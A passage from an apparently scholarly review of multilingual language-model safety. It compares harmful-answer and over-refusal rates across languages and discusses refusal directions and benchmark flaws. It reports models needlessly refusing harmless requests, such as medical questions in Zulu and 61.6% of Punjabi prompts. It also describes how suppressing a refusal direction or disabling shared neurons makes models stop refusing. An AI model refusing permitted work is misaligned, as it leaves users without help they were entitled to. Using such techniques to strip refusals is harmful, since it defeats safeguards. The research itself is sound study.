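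Weak comprehension therefore explains the small models' apparent safety, but not why the closed models did worse outside English. The closed and larger open models identified 60.1–94.7% of goals in the lower-resource languages, and harmful answers still became more common. Scorer error and a shortage of safety data would both produce this pattern. The closed models came from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families and did not include Grok or DeepSeek, for which English was always the weakest language on MultiJail.

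### A shared direction for refusal

Some researchers have looked for the causes inside the models. At each layer, a language model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers called activations. Wang and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result is called the refusal direction, and earlier work in English had found that it controls whether a model refuses.

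The refusal direction is almost the same in different languages. When the researchers suppressed the direction found in English, German, Chinese or Thai, the models stopped refusing in nearly all the other languages. When they strengthened it, harmful answers fell to almost zero in most languages. This is good evidence that a model doesn't learn refusal separately for each language, so a higher harmful-answer rate in Thai more likely means that Thai requests fail to trigger a mechanism the model already has. Yoruba was again the exception, because strengthening the direction in Gemma cut its harmful-answer rate only from 58% to 28%.

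To explain why requests fail to trigger refusal, Wang and colleagues used the silhouette score to measure how clearly each model separates harmful from harmless prompts internally. The score is near 1 when the two groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap.

| Model | English | German | Thai | Chinese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
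| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

All three models score highest in English for separating harmful from harmless prompts, and harmful prompts that got past the refusal mechanism lay between the two groups. Wang and colleagues conclude that weak separation is a key cause of harmful answers outside English. But the scores don't predict which of the other languages are unsafe. Llama scores higher in Yoruba than in German, yet it complied with 83% of the harmful Yoruba prompts and 3.5% of the German ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that Yoruba's score is misleading because its harmful prompts form a compact group that is poorly separated from the harmless ones. That is possible, but it would make the score unreliable for Yoruba, where it matters most.

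Weak separation could result from poor comprehension or a shortage of safety data. It could also result from scorer error, because a model rewarded for harmful Thai answers would have had little reason to associate harmful Thai requests with refusal.

### African languages and shared pathways

The shared direction seems to carry over much less to languages with very little text. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in each language and calculated how much of the English refusal direction it contained. A value of 100% would mean that the English signal is present at full strength, and a negative value that the difference points the other way. At the layer where they report the main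 results, the values for directly translated prompts were:

| Language | Llama | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 5.8% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −1.6% | −0.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | −7.4% | 2.1% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | 27.3% | −7.4% | −1.1% |

Native speakers corrected the translations and also wrote localised versions of the prompts, with local settings and idioms. The localised versions gave values within about three points of those from the translations. Bad translation is therefore unlikely to explain the weak signal, and comprehension or training is a more likely cause.

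This result qualifies Wang and colleagues' finding more than it contradicts it, since they claimed a shared direction only for languages in which a model already refuses reliably. They also searched for the layer and position where the direction had the most effect, while the table uses the same layer for every model. The table also measures activations, not answers. Llama has by far its strongest signal in Swahili, but in the *MPO* study the same model failed to refuse 48.6% of harmful Swahili instructions, more than in any other language tested.

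*Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) looked for chains of connected neurons that are active when a model refuses, and found a small set that English shares with each of nine other languages. Disabling the shared set raised the average harmful-answer rate in the other languages from 31% to 53% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 33% to 92% in Qwen3-8B. Disabling random sets of the same size had almost no effect. Languages that share more of these pathways with English were safer to begin with. With English as the guide, training less than 1% of the parameters cut Gemma's average harmful-answer rate on MultiJail from 12.3% to 2.3% across five languages.

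These results support the explanation that models get too little safety training outside English, because strengthening a link to the model's English behaviour removed most of the gap. Miao and colleagues also argue that poor understanding can't explain the gap. They give the example of a model that correctly answers a general-knowledge question in a language and then complies with a harmful request in the same language. One example can't rule out poor understanding as a cause, and the audits in Somali and Lao suggest that it matters a great deal in small models.

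The connection between safety and language may also differ between models. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, to study Llama, Qwen and Gemma in eight fairly well-resourced languages. In the later layers of Llama and Qwen, the features linked to harmful or harmless answers lie close to those that identify the prompt's language. In Gemma, the two kinds are largely separate. Switching off safety features could also change the language of the answer. This may help explain why the 8B Llama model in Krasnodębska and colleagues' experiment often stopped replying in the user's language after English-only safety training.

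Gemma was also the safest of the three models in 13 of the 14 languages in Wang and colleagues' test, and it refused the most Somali requests. This might be because it separates safety from language more cleanly, but with only three models, any other difference in their training could explain it just as well. These studies of model internals all examined models that were already trained, so none of them observed the scorer either.

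## Refusals of harmless requests, by language

To tell whether a model is careful or simply unhelpful, researchers also need prompts that it should answer. Its over-refusal rate is the share of these prompts that it refuses. Strong models answer nearly all plain questions, so test writers look for harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

A common test for refusals of harmless requests uses a word with two meanings. For example, a wedding photographer might ask "How do I shoot a bride in low light?" (an invented question), but a model that reacts to the word "shoot" may refuse.

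Translation can break this test in two ways. In Swahili, *piga picha* means to take a picture and *piga risasi* means to fire a bullet. A translator who understands the question will choose *piga picha*, so the prompt no longer sounds dangerous and is much easier to answer correctly than the English one. A literal translator might choose *piga risasi*, which turns the prompt into a question about shooting a bride with a gun, and the test then counts a correct refusal as an error. The first choice lowers the over-refusal rate and the second raises it, so a researcher can't correct for them without reading the translations.

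Another method pairs harmful and harmless requests on the same subject. JailbreakBench, an English test set, pairs a request for a guide to cheating in online exams with one for a guide to getting an edge in them. These pairs don't depend on puns, so they should survive translation better, although a translator could easily render "getting an edge" as gaining an unfair advantage. Akinode and colleagues used the set's 100 harmless prompts in seven African languages, with two translators per language correcting a machine translation.

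Checking translated prompts for errors matters in low-resource languages. In *LinguaSafe*, Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) built a safety benchmark of 45,000 entries in 12 languages, partly by adapting English prompts. They sampled 500 entries to check the Bengali and Malay versions. When a language model translated the prompts without revision, 71% of the Bengali translations and 36% of the Malay ones contained errors. After a model criticised and revised each translation, the rates fell to 12% and 3%.

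The translating model and the human reviewers were told that a prompt could become more harmful in translation but never less. This is sensible for a test of harmful requests, but if the same rule applied to the harmless prompts, some of them may have become requests that a model should refuse. People also reviewed how severe each entry was, which may have caught most such cases.

### MORBench

Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, avoided translating test prompts by generating them separately in each language. Their benchmark, MORBench, has 8,400 prompts in English, Chinese, French, Italian, German, Spanish and Japanese. Each language has 100 prompts in each of 12 categories, such as privacy, hate and malware. They built it in five steps:

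1. Mixtral 8×7B, an open language model, wrote harmful prompts in each language, with a target of 2,000 per category.
2. The same model rewrote each one as five prompts that still sound risky but ask for nothing harmful.
3. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o removed any rewritten prompts that were still harmful.
4. The researchers collected 120 harmless prompts per language that several models often refused. They then calculated the average difference between a model's activations for these prompts and its activations for harmful ones.
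5. They ranked the remaining prompts by how closely they matched this difference and kept the top 100 in each category.

The last two steps are meant to find prompts close to the border between what a model answers and what it refuses. For example, LLaMA-2 7B and DeepSeek-R1 14B both refused an English prompt asking for a humorous picture of a politician that respects the politician's rights. Some people would think it reasonable to refuse other examples, such as a French prompt asking for a link to a simulated computer network that contains a model of malicious software, to demonstrate a security product.

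The table shows the share of prompts that each of four models refused. The first LLaMA-2 column covers the larger pool of harmless prompts before the last selection step, and the other columns cover MORBench.

| Language | LLaMA-2 13B, before selection | LLaMA-2 13B | DeepSeek-R1 14B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.7% | 32.8% | 8.8% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Chinese | 5% | 6% | 17% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
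| Italian | 3% | 3% | 7% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| German | 3% | 9% | 13% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| French | 4% | 6% | 4% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Spanish | 4% | 7% | 7% | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| Japanese | 7% | 12% | 8% | 7.0% | 3.4% |

The two newest models refuse far less often than LLaMA-2, with no rate above about 7%. But Gemma 3 refuses about twelve times as many Japanese prompts as English ones, which an average across languages would hide.

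Pan and colleagues emphasise that LLaMA-2 generally refuses more in Japanese and Chinese than in Italian and French. Their figures support this only for the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, which refused 6% of requests in Japanese, 5% in Chinese, 1% in French and none in Italian. The smallest version refused 16% in Japanese, but it refused more in French (8%) than in Chinese (6%). The 13-billion version also refused more in French than in Chinese, by one percentage point. These differences are also small compared with the variation between topics. The smallest version's 8% in French is an average over 12 categories, with a standard deviation of 11 points.

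### Does sparse data make a model more cautious?

Pan and colleagues suggest that models become more cautious in languages where their safety mechanisms are weaker or where training included little harmful text. If so, needless refusals should be most common in low-resource languages, but MORBench does not test this because none of its seven languages is low-resource.

LLaMA-2 refused far more often in English than in any other language, even though English makes up about 90% of its training text and each of the other languages about 0.1%. Most of this excess comes from the way the benchmark selects its prompts. In the pool before selection, the 13B model refused 5.7% of the English prompts and 3–7% in the other languages. Selection raised the English rate almost sixfold and the others threefold at most. LLaMA-2 was therefore about equally cautious in all seven languages, but the selection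 method found prompts it refuses mainly in English. Sparse data can't explain the order of the other languages either, since they all have about the same share of the training text, according to the paper.

DeepSeek-R1 is stronger evidence against the explanation. Its training text is mostly English and Chinese, but the 14B version refused more often in Chinese than in any other language. Its refusal rate in Chinese was already the highest before selection, at 14%.

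The newer models fit the explanation better, because they refuse least or nearly least in English and most in Japanese. However, Japanese is one of the best-resourced languages. The Japanese test may also be faulty. Mixtral's Japanese prompts were repetitive, so the researchers had to generate them over several rounds. The models that removed harmful prompts may also have missed more of them in Japanese, as the judge in the Singapore-led joint test missed half of the unacceptable Japanese answers, and refusing those prompts would be correct. Gemma 3 refused about 84 of the 1,200 Japanese prompts, few enough for two or three Japanese speakers to check in an afternoon.

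Another possible explanation is that models have too few harmless examples that resemble harmful ones in some languages. HaloGuard's early classifier was an extreme case, since it learned to treat all Chinese text as unsafe. Pan and colleagues trained models on 2,400 selected prompts of this kind, with GPT-4o's answer as the preferred reply and the model's own answer as the rejected one. LLaMA-2's refusal rate on MORBench fell only from 32.6% to 31.8%, and Qwen2.5's from 25.4% to 23.9%. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because 2,400 examples may be too few and LLaMA-2's starting rate suggests that the test covered only English. The researchers also don't report whether the trained models answered more harmful requests.

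### Oversensitivity in twelve languages

*LinguaSafe* covers more kinds of language than MORBench. Ning and colleagues sort its languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. They class English, Russian, Chinese, Vietnamese and Czech as high-resource, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Hungarian and Serbian as medium-resource, and only Malay and Bengali as low-resource. People and language models together gave each prompt a severity level from 0 (harmless but easily mistaken for risky) to 3 (severe).

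The benchmark's oversensitivity rate is the average of two figures. The first is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. The second is how often the model selects safe prompts in a multiple-choice test that asks it to pick the unsafe prompts from a set of five. Half of the rate therefore measures the model's skill as a harm classifier, much like the worked model's f, and a model can be poor at this while refusing very few prompts.

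The multiple-choice half also gives partial weight to mildly harmful prompts. In the formula as printed, a medium-risk prompt (level 2) counts as 60% safe, so selecting it counts mostly as a false alarm. The paper's reason for that setting implies a weight of 20% instead. Which version the researchers used is unclear, and the difference could change the rates considerably.

Across the nine models tested, oversensitivity was generally higher than the rate of unsafe answers. Ning and colleagues present the results by language in charts, without a table, and single out Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the text. This model seemed safer in Arabic and Thai than in English, with lower vulnerability scores (7.0 and 5.9, against 14.0), but its oversensitivity was high in both Arabic and Thai. Ning and colleagues suggest that it had too little training on borderline harmless prompts in those two languages. The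 vulnerability scores were much worse in Bengali (24.0) and Malay (26.6), so the model didn't show the extra caution in low-resource languages that Pan and colleagues' explanation predicts.

The result for Arabic and Thai may be partly an artefact of how the paper defines vulnerability, which is the average of the rate of unsafe answers and the "true negative rate" from the multiple-choice test. A true negative is normally a harmless prompt that the model leaves unselected. If the paper uses the term this way, a model that wrongly selected another 10% of the harmless prompts would score 5 points higher on oversensitivity and 5 points lower on vulnerability, even if its answers to requests stayed the same.

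But this reading would also mean that Claude selected at least 88% of the harmless prompts in Thai, which seems too high. The reported figure may instead be the share of harmful prompts that Claude failed to select. In that case, the pattern would be evidence that Claude was stricter in Arabic and Thai on both harmful and harmless prompts. Either way, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, and its results may not apply to current ones.

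### Evidence from low-resource languages

Few studies have measured over-refusal in low-resource languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts in six of them. Averaged over these languages and several models, the refusal rate was 43.9% for harmful prompts and 9.9% for harmless ones. Without Yoruba, the harmless rate falls to 6.5% and the harmful rate stays at 43.9%. If each language has equal weight in the average, the models refused about 27% of the harmless Yoruba prompts (6 × 9.9 − 5 × 6.5 = 26.9).

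A single average for low-resource languages would therefore overstate over-refusal in five of them and understate it in the sixth, Yoruba. It is unclear why Yoruba stands out. The paper checked its translations by translating them back into English and comparing the meaning, which wouldn't reveal unnatural wording or a phrase that sounds more threatening to Yoruba speakers than the English original. Machine translation is a plausible cause, because Google Translate has trouble with Yoruba accent marks.

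Refusal rates were much higher in some South Asian languages. Of the roughly 125 harmless prompts that Pattnayak and Chowdhuri used, Mistral 7B refused 77 (61.6%) in Punjabi. Qwen and Llama models refused roughly 22–33% in most of the twelve languages, while Grok 3 and GPT-4o refused the fewest. Because the sample is small, the Punjabi figure is uncertain by about nine points either way, but that is far too little to explain why it is so high.

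Pattnayak and Chowdhuri attribute the differences to both the model and the language. Excessive caution probably doesn't explain most of the Punjabi refusals, since some of the harmless prompts are plain factual questions. A small model that can't read Punjabi well may apologise and say it can't help, and GPT-4o, which labelled the answers, could reasonably count that as a refusal.

Akinode and colleagues found no clear gap in refusal rates between English and the African languages on their harmless prompts. Models often refused close to half of the prompts in both, but gave more off-target answers in the African languages. A rate near 50% is hard to interpret, especially since Gemma 3 refused under 1% of MORBench's English prompts. None of the judge's three labels fits a helpful answer to a harmless question, so the judge may have mislabeled some helpful answers.

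The African results also need to be compared with *AfriGuard*, which found that models rarely refused safe prompts in its African languages. The models may have judged the prompts well, or they may have understood too little to notice anything alarming.

*HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on 400 open-ended medical questions in each of nine languages. It counted an answer as a refusal only if the model explicitly declined and gave no useful information. GPT-4o refused about 16 of the 3,600 questions (0.44%). Eight of those were in Zulu and 6 in Swahili, which leaves about 2 across the other seven languages.

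Almost all the people left without an answer would have been Zulu or Swahili speakers, although even they would get an answer at least 98% of the time. Among the newer models, GPT-5.4 refused about twice in 3,600 questions, o4-mini once and Gemini 3 Flash never. The researchers caution that the differences may come from each company's policies as well as from the models. The questions were ordinary medical ones, not written to sound dangerous. Refusal rates could be much higher for questions that do sound dangerous, such as a worried parent asking about the lethal dose of a painkiller.

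### When few refusals are a bad sign

A low over-refusal rate helps users only if the model gives useful answers to the prompts it doesn't refuse. Suppose a model refuses 5 of 100 harmless requests in English and answers the other 95 well. Of 100 harmless requests in Wolof, it refuses 3, gives unusable answers to 57 and answers 40 well. Its over-refusal rate is lower in Wolof (3% against 5%), but Wolof speakers get no useful answer 60% of the time. If the unusable answers are excluded, the over-refusal rate is higher in Wolof, because the model refuses 3 of the 43 requests it seems to understand, or 7%.

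*MSTS* (2025) is a safety test for models that read images as well as text. Each prompt in its multilingual part pairs a picture with a short question that begins "Should I". The researchers labelled an answer "safe by accident" if the model misunderstood the prompt or produced nonsense. For MiniCPM-2.6, a small open model, 5.0% of answers in English were safe by accident, compared with an average of 47.8% across ten other languages, including 76.5% in Farsi and 82.0% in Arabic. The prompts were unsafe, so the test doesn't measure over-refusal, but a model that misreads most Arabic prompts would probably refuse few harmless ones and help with few of them.

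Nawal and colleagues' audit of web-browsing models has a separate category for replies in which the model declines because of the language of the web page or of the requested answer. These refusals have nothing to do with harm, but a simple refusal detector would count them as over-refusal.

An over-refusal test in a low-resource language should report at least the shares of helpful answers and refusals, and should count language complaints separately. Dahir's Somali test reported both shares, and Gemma 2's low share of helpful answers on it is a better measure of the model's usefulness to Somali speakers than any refusal rate.

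### Do the two failures rise together?

A model can both answer more harmful requests and refuse more harmless ones in a language where it distinguishes the two less well. If only its readiness to refuse differs between languages, a language with more harmful answers will have fewer needless refusals.

The table compares the worked model's three cases with the rates from the study of six low-resource languages. The Yoruba rates come from the same subtraction as before.

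| Setting | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked model, English | 83% | 14% | 69 |
| Worked model, missed harm | 40% | 14% | 26 |
| Worked model, false alarms | 86% | 60% | 26 |
| Five low-resource languages | 43.9% | 6.5% | 37 |
| Yoruba | about 44% | about 27% | 17 |

The five languages look like the missed-harm case, with few refusals of either kind. Yoruba doesn't match any of the three cases. Models refused harmful requests in Yoruba no more often than in the other five languages, but refused harmless ones about four times as often. In the worked model, a scorer that made both kinds of error could produce this pattern. If it flagged 44% of harmful answers and 25% of harmless ones, the policy would refuse 44% of harmful requests and 27% of harmless ones. However, models that understood Yoruba poorly would behave similarly,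 and the developers may not have trained these models on any Yoruba safety data.

The same study also tested a way to make the models refuse more harmful requests in these languages. Across all six languages, the version that used both high-resource and low-resource data raised refusals of harmful prompts from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. That is a gain of about eight percentage points on harmful prompts for each point on harmless ones. In Yoruba, refusals of harmful prompts rose from about 44% to 70%, and refusals of harmless ones from about 27% to 28%. A large part of the failure to refuse harmful requests could therefore be fixed without making the models much more cautious in general.

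Pan and colleagues' data allow a similar comparison in better-resourced languages, because they also measured how often models complied with the harmful prompts from which they built MORBench. Baichuan2, a Chinese model with 13 billion parameters, gave these results:

| Language | Complied with harmful prompts | Refused harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| German | 50% | 0% |
| French | 45% | 0% |
| Italian | 41% | 0% |
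| English | 39% | 1.6% |
| Spanish | 38% | 2% |
| Chinese | 12% | 3% |
| Japanese | 12% | 2% |

These results are only weak evidence of a trade-off. The model refused no harmless prompts in the three languages in which it complied most with harmful ones, but the over-refusal rates are all so low that the differences amount to a few dozen prompts. The compliance rates may also be unreliable. Pan and colleagues counted a harmful prompt as accepted only if two harm classifiers agreed, and for all ten models they tested, the rate in Chinese was the lowest or within a point of the lowest. It seems unlikely that models from three different families would all be safest in Chinese. The classifiers may have missed harm in Chinese, or Mixtral may have written milder Chinese prompts.

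The pattern does not hold in LLaMA-2 either. Both versions tested complied with harmful prompts most often in German, at 8% and 10%, and German was also one of the languages in which the 13B version refused harmless prompts most often. Together with the Yoruba result, this is a reason to doubt that languages with one of these failures generally avoid the other.

A developer can also create a trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones without noticing it, for example by training on a set such as RefusEU, where every preferred answer is a refusal, and then testing only on harmful prompts. Adding harmless prompts to the test would let the developer compare the two refusal rates for each language, as the tables here do. A rise in both rates would mean the model had become stricter, while a wider gap between them would mean it had become better at telling harmful prompts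 from harmless ones.
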